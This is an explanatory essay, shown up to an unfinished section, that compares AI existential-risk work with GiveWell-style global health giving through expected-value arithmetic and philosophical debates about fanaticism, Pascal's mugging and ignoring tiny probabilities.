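# Small probabilities and very large payoffs: the expected-value case for AI risk work over global health, and how to state its uncertainty

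## The calculation and its parts

Many arguments for working on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rather than on global health multiply a small probability of making a difference by a very large payoff. They concern the most severe risks, above all the possibility that AI systems more capable than people cause human extinction. Global health is the usual point of comparison because some charities in that field save lives at a fairly low and well-studied cost. A donor with a million dollars, or a graduate choosing a career, can compare the two causes in dollars per life saved. People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, often make this comparison. They disagree about nearly every number in it, and about whether to base any decision on it.

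### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* introduces the idea with two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, and otherwise saves nobody. B's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 lives, compared with one life for A. B will never save exactly 10 people, because it saves either 1,000 or, far more probably, none.

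Computing this number does not yet commit anyone to acting on it. That takes a further rule, which decision theorists call expected utility maximization: choose the option with the highest expected value. The rule favors B over A. It also ranks B level with a charity that has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people, since that product is again 10. One can go on trading probability for payoff like this without end, and at some point many people stop trusting the rule. (The best-known case is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an absurdly unlikely promise of a huge payoff wins on expected value.)

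### The formula for AI risk

In the AI case the payoff is the avoidance of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. A world in which people survive but can never again overrule the machines that govern them might fall under the second half of that definition. The simplest version of the calculation leaves such outcomes aside and counts only deaths:

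**expected lives saved per dollar = (people at stake) × (baseline risk) × (share of the risk removed) ÷ (cost)**

On the narrowest count, the people at stake are the roughly 8 billion now alive. Baseline risk is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes the action. The action's tractability is the share of that risk that a given amount of extra work or money removes. Multiplying baseline risk by tractability gives the difference made, which is how much the action changes the probability of the catastrophe.

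As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose $1 billion of safety research lowers the chance of 8 billion deaths by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. That saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the same $1 billion lowers the chance by only one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. Both reductions sound tiny, and few people have an intuition for which is more realistic, but the cost per life differs by a factor of 100.

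### What a life costs in global health

The benchmark comes from GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donors' money to the most cost-effective programs it can find. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists four programs with their average cost per life saved over 2022 to 2024. The averages are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. At $1,250 per expected life, AI research costs about a quarter to a third as much as these programs, and at $125,000 it costs between 23 and 36 times as much.

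In an explanation of its methods that it has since updated, GiveWell (2021) rounds each cost per life saved up to the nearest $500, because its models are not precise enough to separate programs that differ by a few hundred dollars. The cost also varies by location. Two grants that GiveWell made in March 2024 for the same malaria medicine worked out at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* gives the full range for that medicine as about $2,000 to $7,000 per death averted.

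For a comparison involving a billion dollars, the gap between average and marginal cost probably matters more. Marginal cost is what the next donation pays to save a life. GiveWell's example is an imagined bed-net charity that can spend $1 million where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each, and then $2 million in less affected areas, saving 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000.

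GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 year and estimated that the programs it funded would save 86,000 lives. The count of lives covers only grants aimed mainly at reducing deaths, so dividing one figure by the other does not give a cost per life. GiveWell expects its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion. In November 2026, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures promised a further $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants, though he expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund. Saving a life with the next billion dollars may therefore cost more than the listed figures. But even if GiveWell's highest figure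 doubled to $11,000, the research in the weaker AI illustration, at $125,000 per expected life, would still cost about eleven times as much.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

Both illustrations count only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and counting those can reverse the second result. Suppose, again for illustration, that 800 billion lives are at stake, a hundred times the present population. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk then saves 800,000 expected lives, and the cost per expected life saved falls from $125,000 back to $1,250.

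Some people use far larger numbers. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from an estimate that 10³⁶ people could ultimately inhabit the Milky Way. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of doom, so averting one would save 10³⁰ expected lives. With a population that large, even a million-fold error in GiveWell's estimates of the cost to save a life would not change which option has the higher expected value.

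Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. In the illustrations, the case for AI work depends on this view only when the estimated reduction in risk is small. Someone who believes that $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points can prefer AI research to malaria nets for the sake of people already alive, but at the one-in-a-million figure they would have to count future generations too.

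### Baseline risk and difference made

A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% is estimating the baseline risk. One donation or one career may change that risk by an amount thousands or millions of times smaller. In much of the dispute, people confuse the two. A critic objects to giving up sure benefits for a one-in-a-million chance, and a defender replies that 10% is not a tiny probability. Both may be right, because the critic means the difference made and the defender means the baseline.

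GiveWell's malaria arithmetic shows how to keep them apart. GiveWell (2024) traced what $3,000 accomplishes through a program in Nigeria:

- The money delivers 2,189 monthly courses of preventive medicine at about $1.37 each, enough to cover 498 young children for a malaria season.
- Without the program, malaria would kill 4.1 children a year in the protected population, which includes some older children who benefit because the disease spreads less. This is the baseline.
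- About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, fall in the season when the medicine gives protection.
- Trials suggest that the medicine cuts these deaths by 46%, which averts 1.3 of them.
- Other funders respond to the donation by moving some of their own money elsewhere. After subtracting that effect, GiveWell credits the $3,000 with 1.0 life.

So the donation removes about a quarter of the baseline, and a reader who saw only the 4.1 would overstate its effect fourfold. An estimate for AI research needs the same steps: how much of the risk comes from the problem the research addresses, how well a solution would work, whether anyone would use it, and whether someone else would have done the research anyway. GiveWell can use mortality statistics and controlled trials, but there are no trials of extinction, so the AI estimate has to rely on judgment at each step.

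The table uses invented figures to show how the result changes when the baseline and the tractability vary separately. Each row assumes $1 billion spent on safety research and 8 billion lives at stake.

| Baseline risk | Share of it removed | Difference made | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
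| 10% | 0.001% | 1 in a million | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 50% | 0.0002% | 1 in a million | 8,000 | $125,000 |

The work is much less cost-effective here for a person who thinks catastrophe is as likely as not (the last row) than for a person who puts it at 1%. The baseline risk still matters, because research can't remove more risk than there is. Below that limit, cost-effectiveness depends on tractability rather than on the baseline.

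A high baseline risk does not establish how much risk a given sum removes, which a donor choosing between causes needs to know. An exchange from October 2025 shows how easily this can be missed. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten) objected to a paper that valued each life at $10 million, and so valued sparing a person a 1% risk of death at $100,000. The commenter noted that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for roughly $5,000, about 2,000 times less than $10 million. The paper's reasoning may well show that people facing such a risk should be willing to pay a great deal to remove it, but not how much removing it would cost. If it took $100,000 per person, the price would be $10 million per expected life saved.

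### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level such as automating AI research, affect both the baseline and the tractability. A short timeline leaves little time for work that is slow to produce results, such as training new researchers. It may also raise the baseline if safety methods are not ready.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. They expect a slow takeoff to go better, partly because the danger would be visible and society might do hundreds of times more safety work than before. Work done today would then be a small part of the total. In a fast takeoff, it might be most of the safety work ever done, so each extra unit would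 probably matter more. Early research may therefore be most valuable in the scenario with the higher baseline risk.

They also warn that publicity about the power of self-improving AI might encourage people to build it, and so bring on a faster takeoff. The difference made would then be negative, which is easy to miss in the formula, and a larger population at stake would make the result worse.

### Testing the inputs

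In September 2025, Michael Dickens answered the forum question *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* by writing that nobody can estimate a donation's effect on extinction risk with anything close to GiveWell's rigor. He wrote that rough estimates are possible but need made-up numbers for highly uncertain inputs, and that "changing the inputs would radically change the results." Sensitivity analysis means changing a calculation's inputs to see which ones alter its conclusion. It cannot make the guessed inputs more accurate.

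One-at-a-time variation moves a single input across its plausible range while the others stay fixed. A break-even value is the input value at which two options give the same result. Monte Carlo simulation draws every input at random from a stated range, computes the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results vary.

With 8 billion people at stake, $1 billion of AI research breaks even with GiveWell's $3,500 to $5,500 per life if it lowers the risk by between one in 44,000 and one in 28,000. If it lowers the risk by only one in a million, it breaks even when roughly 180 to 290 billion people are at stake. Readers can judge whether these break-even values seem reachable without first agreeing on a best guess.

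Ghenis's interactive model in *MacKenzie Scott's giving, in QALYs* combines Monte Carlo simulation with one-at-a-time variation. It estimates the health effects of the philanthropist's $26.3 billion in donations in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count years of life but give less weight to those spent in poor health. Changing one setting, the degree of trust in the underlying studies, from skeptical to credulous raises the estimate from about 70,000 QALYs to about 200,000. This nearly threefold change, in a field where there are studies to debate, is much smaller than the hundredfold difference between the two AI illustrations.

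### Four positions

People take four main positions on whether such calculations should guide choices. Some would follow expected value however small the probability. Others would give very small probabilities less weight than the formula does, or ignore them altogether. A third group argues that the probabilities in the AI case are no smaller than those people already act on when they vote or fasten a seat belt, so the puzzles about tiny chances do not arise. A fourth group holds, much as Dickens does, that the estimates are too poorly supported to take at face value, whichever rule for small probabilities is correct.

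## Follow expected value however small the probability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied expected value to human extinction, with no exception for small probabilities, in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom estimated that a civilization that spread through space and ran minds on computers could contain at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, and then supposed that this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right. That still leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point," or one part in 10²⁰, would therefore save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. (Bostrom's own answer is smaller, a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. Either number dwarfs anything a health charity could do.)

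Bostrom also did the calculation without assuming space travel or digital minds. If there are 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

These results depend on the assumptions that each additional life adds as much value as the one before and that halving the probability of a payoff halves its weight in the decision. How much risk a particular donation removes is a separate question.

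### An estimate for AI safety

In *The case for strong longtermism*, which defends the view that far-future effects matter most, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate how much spending could reduce the risk from AI. They start from at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. They consider this figure highly conservative because expert judgments tend to fall between 1% and 10%. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of this risk. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, in the chance of catastrophe.

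The remaining input is the expected number of future beings, for which they use three values. The table shows the lives saved per $100 at each value, for AI safety and for two other ways of reducing extinction risk. For comparison, they estimate that saving a life with bed nets costs about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.

| Expected future beings | What the figure assumes | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Asteroid detection |
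|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | Some chance of space settlement or digital minds | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, and nothing larger | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 10 billion lives a century on Earth for a million years | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

In the bottom row, only AI safety still beats bed nets, by a factor of 4,000. It also has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid estimate draws on a sky survey with a known cost, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety work. They cite nothing for the claim that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes.

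They also describe inputs for which their argument fails. If the future holds 10¹⁴ beings, the baseline risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves 0.001 lives in expectation, fewer than $100 spent on bed nets. They consider this combination unreasonable but grant that the point is contentious.

Most of the benefit goes to people who do not yet exist. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a one-in-100,000 reduction in risk saves 80,000 lives for $1 billion, or $12,500 each, which is more than twice the cost per life of the most expensive program on GiveWell's list. But some of the long-run benefit does not depend on bringing more people into existence. In some AI scenarios the future population is huge either way, and a permanent AI ruler, or a dictator who uses AI to hold power forever, makes people's lives worse.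 A person who sees no harm in preventing future lives could still want to avoid those outcomes.

The probabilities are even smaller for a single donor. If the effect is proportional, someone who gives $10,000 toward that $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill compare this to choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation, but a person who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. They regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They tentatively favor expected value, partly because they distrust intuitions about very low probabilities and partly because, for society as a whole, the probabilities are no smaller than some that people already act on.

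### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced Pascal's mugging in a 2007 online post. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so these few symbols name a number far too large to write out in ordinary notation. Yudkowsky worries that adding a symbol makes the threat vastly larger without making it less believable to anything like the same degree. With a large enough number, paying has the higher expected value.

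In Bostrom's version, published in 2009, the mugger has forgotten to bring a weapon, so he bargains with Blaise Pascal instead. He offers to return double the contents of Pascal's wallet the next day. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the offer, and eventually claims magic powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Whatever probability Pascal names, the mugger can outweigh it with a larger promise, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance is one in 10¹⁶, for example, a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth 100 happy days in expectation.

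The story is a problem for the view because the mugger needs no evidence. Anyone willing to tell a big enough lie can take the money, and the trick works more predictably on a victim who calculates carefully. Pascal could reply that a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to come true, which would block the mugging without changing the decision rule. This is reasonable to believe about a stranger who benefits from exaggerating, but a defender of expected value would need it to hold for every source of large numbers, including physics and demography.

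Dylan Balfour's 2021 paper *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the mugger harder to dismiss. Bostrom's mugger relied on magic, but Balfour's meets a descendant of Pascal and cites research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. Scholars have published estimates of enormous future populations, and handing over a wallet might, with some minuscule probability, affect whether humanity survives. The victim therefore can't dismiss the payoff as the mugger's invention, and would have to dispute how likely handing over the wallet is to affect humanity's survival, or whether the effect would be good or bad.

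Still, many people who would refuse a mugger would fund a research project with a tiny chance of success, even if the two had the same expected value. There is reason to treat them differently, since the mugger picks the payoff after hearing the victim's doubts and profits from being believed, whereas other scientists can check a project's claims and stop it if it goes nowhere. Someone who follows expected value can account for these differences when assigning the probabilities. But if the two options still have equal expected value, the rule ranks them equally, and a person who prefers the project is relying on some other principle.

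### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that getting *V* with probability ε is better than getting *v* for certain. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. Wilkinson argues that people should accept fanaticism even if they reject expected value theory.

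The leading example is a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets, which would certainly prevent one death, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favors it even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong but gives it little weight, because people handle low probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but it isn't yet a reason to believe the opposite.

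Defenders of expected value often say that maximizing it does well on average when a person faces many independent gambles. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and not long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-billion gamble. Wilkinson answers that in ethics the relevant gambles include everyone's decisions, not just one person's. That reply seems weaker for extinction than for most causes. Thousands of donors to AI safety are all betting on the same event, so their results won't average out as independent gambles would.

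### A chain of small trades

Wilkinson's simplest argument goes back to the philosopher Nick Beckstead. It starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than that. A very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still, and so on. If each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first, even though its chance of saving anyone can be arbitrarily small.

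In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the chance by 0.1% of its current value.

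| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades the person dies that night, as expected. Beckstead and Thomas generalize the story into a trilemma. On a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, every trade is acceptable, and so is the whole series. On a timid theory, at least one trade is unacceptable because no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for the tiny drop in its probability. The only other possibility is an intransitive theory, on which every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first.

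They mostly leave intransitivity aside, though they think the paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously. Intransitivity is a serious problem for anyone who wants a theory to guide choices, because a person who prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first ticket to the last, could trade in a circle forever.

Timidity looks cheaper at first. Wilkinson concedes that, apart from the clash with intuition, rejecting one of the small trades raises no obvious problem. The usual way to justify it is to put a ceiling on value, so that after some number of happy years more of them add almost nothing. (Others set a probability below which payoffs stop counting. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, applies such a threshold to the small changes in probability as well.)

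Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to try to make timid theories harder to accept. If the golden ticket comes up, which has a 10% chance, a machine saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large, is no better than this. Suppose the machine is changed to save 10,000 people, but with a 1% failure rate, and to save 999 when it fails. That is surely an improvement. A second change makes it save 100,000 normally and 998 when it fails. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody when it fails. If every change was an improvement, the timid theory is wrong. Keeping the theory means saying that at some step, losing one life in a case with a 0.1% chance mattered at least as much as saving ten times as many people in a case 99 times more likely. This seems much harder to accept than turning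 down the devil.

A ceiling on value also leads to implausible recommendations at ordinary odds. Suppose 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life come very close to the limit. One coin toss gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A theory with this ceiling can recommend the first toss, because multiplying the happy years by 10⁷⁰ adds less value than one more second of misery takes away.

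Another option is to reject the demand for a theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post written in response to the deathbed story, treats decision theory as a tool that people can use when it helps and can sometimes violate without being irrational. On this view, a paradox counts against the theory. The view has some appeal, since people made decisions for thousands of years without decision theory. But a donor who stops using it when values become huge can't use it to weigh 10²⁴ future lives, and must compare AI research with bed nets in some other way.

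### The same choice at a different scale

Wilkinson's next argument concerns choices that have the same structure and differ only in size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic of fanaticism thinks no payoff makes a one-in-a-billion chance better than saving 100 lives for certain. The critic must then say whether any payoff would make such a chance better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson thinks both possible answers are bad.

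The critic might say that some enormous payoff does make the gamble better than one sure life. If both payoffs are then multiplied by 100, the choice is between 100 sure lives and the same one-in-a-billion chance of a payoff 100 times as large. The critic no longer prefers the gamble, even though the probabilities and the ratio between the payoffs are unchanged. People reasonably choose this way with money because a second million dollars is less useful than the first. Wilkinson replies that a life is worth the same however many other people there are. Denying this counts the size of the stakes twice, once in valuing the outcomes and again in choosing between them.

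Alternatively, the critic might say that a one-in-a-billion chance of any payoff, however large, is never better than a sure good, however small. This keeps the ranking the same at every scale. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as one likes, where no payoff at the lower one beats even the most trivial benefit at the higher one. If the cutoff fell near 1%, a 1.0000% chance of saving a trillion people might be no better than a 1.0001% chance of curing one headache. A donor would need impossibly precise probabilities to use such a theory. Critics can reply that fanaticism is also sensitive to tiny differences in probability, because a payoff can decide the choice at a minuscule probability but counts for nothing at zero. Wilkinson thinks a large change there is less strange, because impossible and possible differ in kind.

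The first answer seems easier to accept, because a person can think that caution should grow with the stakes and grant that the ranking then depends on scale.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

A donor who counts all value equally, wherever and whenever it occurs, is in effect comparing whole histories of the universe. Most of that history stays the same whatever the donor does, but Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism can't always ignore that part.

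If value has a ceiling, how much a new benefit matters depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a way to greatly improve the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. On this kind of theory, the improvement could be trivial just because many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

Other non-fanatical theories avoid this, because adding a known amount of value to every outcome doesn't change their rankings. For them the trouble comes from uncertainty. Compare saving one life for certain with a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a vast number, and suppose a critic judges the gamble no better than the sure life. Now include everything that happened in ancient Egypt, whose total value the donor doesn't know. The argument then runs as follows:

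- Pick any target for the total value of history. The sure life makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if everything else falls short by one life or less.
- The gamble wins only once in 1,000 times, but when it does, it makes up almost any shortfall.
- If the donor's uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough, a shortfall of one life or less is always less than a thousandth as likely as a shortfall of any size.
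- The gamble then gives a better chance than the sure life of reaching every possible target.

It's very hard to deny stochastic dominance, the principle that an option with a better chance of reaching every level of value is the better option. This principle is much weaker than expected value theory, but under it the critic must now prefer the gamble, purely because of uncertainty about events that neither option affects.

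Wilkinson then moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley civilization, about which archaeologists still have a lot to learn. Suppose many years of research could establish exactly how much value it contained. Whatever the answer, the critic would again judge the gamble no better than the sure life. The critic already knows this, yet must prefer the gamble until the research is done.

One way out is to deny that anyone's uncertainty has the required shape. The uncertainty must have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more likely than under an ordinary bell curve. Wilkinson admits that a person may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule this out, but fat tails are harder to rule out for the number of inhabited planets. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, whom Wilkinson cites, argues that reasonable uncertainty about that number is enough to favor many gambles with probabilities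 as low as one in a billion, and probably lower. If he is right, rejecting fanaticism would let a donor avoid fewer long shots than it seems to.

A critic could also consider only the difference the donor makes, instead of comparing whole histories. Egypt and the distant planets then become irrelevant. But the donor may then choose an option with a worse chance of reaching every level of total value, which is odd for someone who aims to make the world better. Some people may find that acceptable, particularly if they think charity is about what they themselves accomplish.

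### What fanaticism costs

Fanaticism has a problem much like the one about the Indus Valley. The St. Petersburg gamble, a puzzle from the eighteenth century, offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but the gamble always yields a finite amount. Someone who follows expected value therefore prefers the gamble to every one of its possible results. After learning the result of one of two independent St. Petersburg gambles, this person would always trade it for the unknown result of the other, even though neither gamble was better beforehand.

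Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory has this problem or a worse one, whether or not it uses expected values. This result greatly weakens Wilkinson's argument, because fanatics too can know in advance that they'll revise a judgment whatever they learn. They could avoid the problem by insisting that no real gamble has unlimited payoffs, but they would have to be certain of that, and fanaticism gives weight to remote possibilities.

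Infinite payoffs create a further problem. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good beats any sure good, then the same chance of an infinite good must too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build an extremely good society or spend nearly everything searching for a way to achieve infinite value. Fanatics would choose the search and continue it even as they grew more confident that it was hopeless.

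When the view is taken this far, the calculations that made it attractive no longer matter, because any chance of infinite value outweighs any finite number of future lives, whether 10¹⁴ or 10⁵². The practical advice might still be similar. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a flourishing civilization would be best placed to find infinite value if it exists, so protecting humanity's future could be the right choice either way. But the main reason to prevent extinction would then be the remote chance of an infinite payoff, and the billions of deaths would add almost nothing to the case.

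These problems might persuade someone to choose a timid theory. But few people could be certain that it was correct, and Beckstead and Thomas show that the remaining doubt can bring back fanaticism. Suppose a person gives each moral theory a weight and adds up the weighted scores, as expected utility theory does for other kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the person also prefers an option whenever at least one of those theories ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. If even one of the theories places no limit on value, the weighted total has no limit either, however small that theory's weight, and the person must choose as a fanatic would. The person could avoid this by acting only on the theory that seems most likely, but someone 51% confident in a timid theory would then ignore the other 49%.

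## Give very small probabilities less weight

Three well-known decision rules give tiny probabilities less weight than expected value does. The simplest ignores any probability below a threshold. Another caps the value an outcome can have. A third, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, lets a payoff's weight shrink faster than its probability.

On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, a $10,000 donation would save 2.5 lives if spent on bed nets, or lower the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion if spent on AI work. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the AI work would save 10,000 lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the bed nets.

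### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. He took the number from mortality tables, where it was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk men of that age don't usually worry about. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that every decision problem has some positive probability below which a rational person need not consider an outcome, much as an engineer works to a tolerance, but named no universal figure. Bradley Monton, who defended the rule in 2019, lets the threshold vary from person to person and puts his own near one in two quadrillion.

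Two people can agree to treat probabilities below a threshold as zero and still disagree about whether AI work is a better use of a donation than nets, because the answer depends on the threshold. The donor's one-in-ten-billion chance counts as zero under Buffon's threshold, so the nets come out ahead, but it counts in full under Monton's, so AI work comes out ahead by the full factor of 4,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, even a one-dollar donation (a one-in-100-trillion chance) is above Monton's threshold, and only gifts of less than about five cents fall below it.

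The result of the rule also depends on how finely a person divides the outcomes. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of saving about 1,000 people. A donor who treats "about 1,000 saved" as one outcome will count it under Buffon's threshold. If the donor instead divides the same outcome into 200 equally likely totals, from 901 to 1,100, each has a one in 20,000 chance, and the donor will ignore them all.

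Defenders can repair this by arranging the outcomes from worst to best and trimming a fixed amount of probability, say 0.01%, from each end. A 1% chance then keeps 0.99 percentage points, however finely the donor divides it. Defenders can also use the trimmed outcomes to break ties, so that a free one-in-a-million chance of a prize is still better than no chance.

But trimming does little to stop the argument for AI work. Suppose the baseline risk of extinction is 10%. Neither extinction nor survival is improbable enough to trim, so a donation that moves one ten-billionth of the probability from extinction to survival counts in full. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nearly every real long shot has this form. In an election, for example, a candidate has a middling chance of winning without any one person's vote, and that vote raises the chance very slightly.

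A critic could apply the threshold to the change in probability instead, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests. Tarsney proves that a fully general rule of this kind conflicts with three modest principles: that preferences never run in a circle, that a certain better outcome beats a certain worse one, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. In an invented example, there are a million equally likely ways the world could be, and a person ignores any change in probability of one in a million or less. The person is offered a trade that saves one extra life in every possibility but costs a million lives in the first. They accept, because the loss has only a one-in-a-million chance. The next trade does the same with the second possibility, and so on. After a million trades, every possibility has gained a million lives and lost a million lives, so the person is back where they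 started, even though they counted each trade as an improvement.

Nobody will face a million such trades in a row, so this probably matters less to a donor than to a theorist. A related problem, in which different people make the choices, is much more practical.

### Many people ignoring the same risk

In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that someone who ignores tiny probabilities can still be a longtermist. She defends this at length in a working paper, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, which also has a forum summary. One argument against her view is that no individual has more than a negligible chance of affecting whether humanity survives.

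She replies that ignoring very small probabilities can lead to disaster if everyone does it. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a million people can each launch a rocket at a small cost. Each rocket has an independent one-in-a-million chance of deflecting the asteroid (the numbers are invented). If everyone launches, the chance that at least one rocket succeeds is about 63%. But if everyone ignores one-in-a-million chances, nobody launches and the asteroid hits.

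A person who ignores small probabilities could respond by applying the threshold to the whole group's chance of success. The rocket owners would then launch. This seems right for the asteroid, but it requires a way to decide who belongs to the group. A donor to AI safety might count this year's donors, or everyone who will ever work on the problem. A wide enough group could put many long shots above the threshold, and the rule would then exclude much less than its defenders want.

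### A ceiling on value

With bounded value, we still multiply each outcome's probability by its value, but the value can't exceed a fixed limit. The standard axioms of decision theory allow this. As Tarsney points out in *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), they require a person to maximize the expectation of some quantity that rises with the number of lives saved, but it can rise as slowly as one likes. The axioms don't even require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving ten.

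If nothing a donor achieves can count for more than saving a billion lives, a one-in-ten-billion chance of success is worth at most a tenth of a life, however many people the future holds. That is less than the 2.5 lives from the nets.

The result is quite different if the ceiling applies to the total value of the world. Let a history with *n* lives in it have the value *n* / (*n* + 10¹²), which climbs toward 1 and never reaches it. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so extinction now would leave a total value of about 0.09. Survival, with 10¹⁴ further lives, would bring the total to about 0.99. Suppose again that extinction has a 10% chance. The donor's options then compare as follows:

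- **AI donation:** a one-in-ten-billion shift from 0.09 to 0.99 adds about 9 × 10⁻¹¹.
- **Bed nets:** 2.5 more lives add about 2 × 10⁻¹², but only in the 10% of cases where humanity dies out. In the other 90% the total is already so close to the ceiling that they add almost nothing. The expected gain is about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

With the ceiling, the AI donation is still more than 400 times better, down from 4,000 times. But the ceiling also makes the lives saved for certain nearly worthless in the most likely future. Beckstead and Thomas found the same feature very strange in their case of remote galaxies. A ceiling on value favors bed nets only if it applies to the donor's own achievement, and few moral theories give a reason to put it there.

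### Buchak's rule

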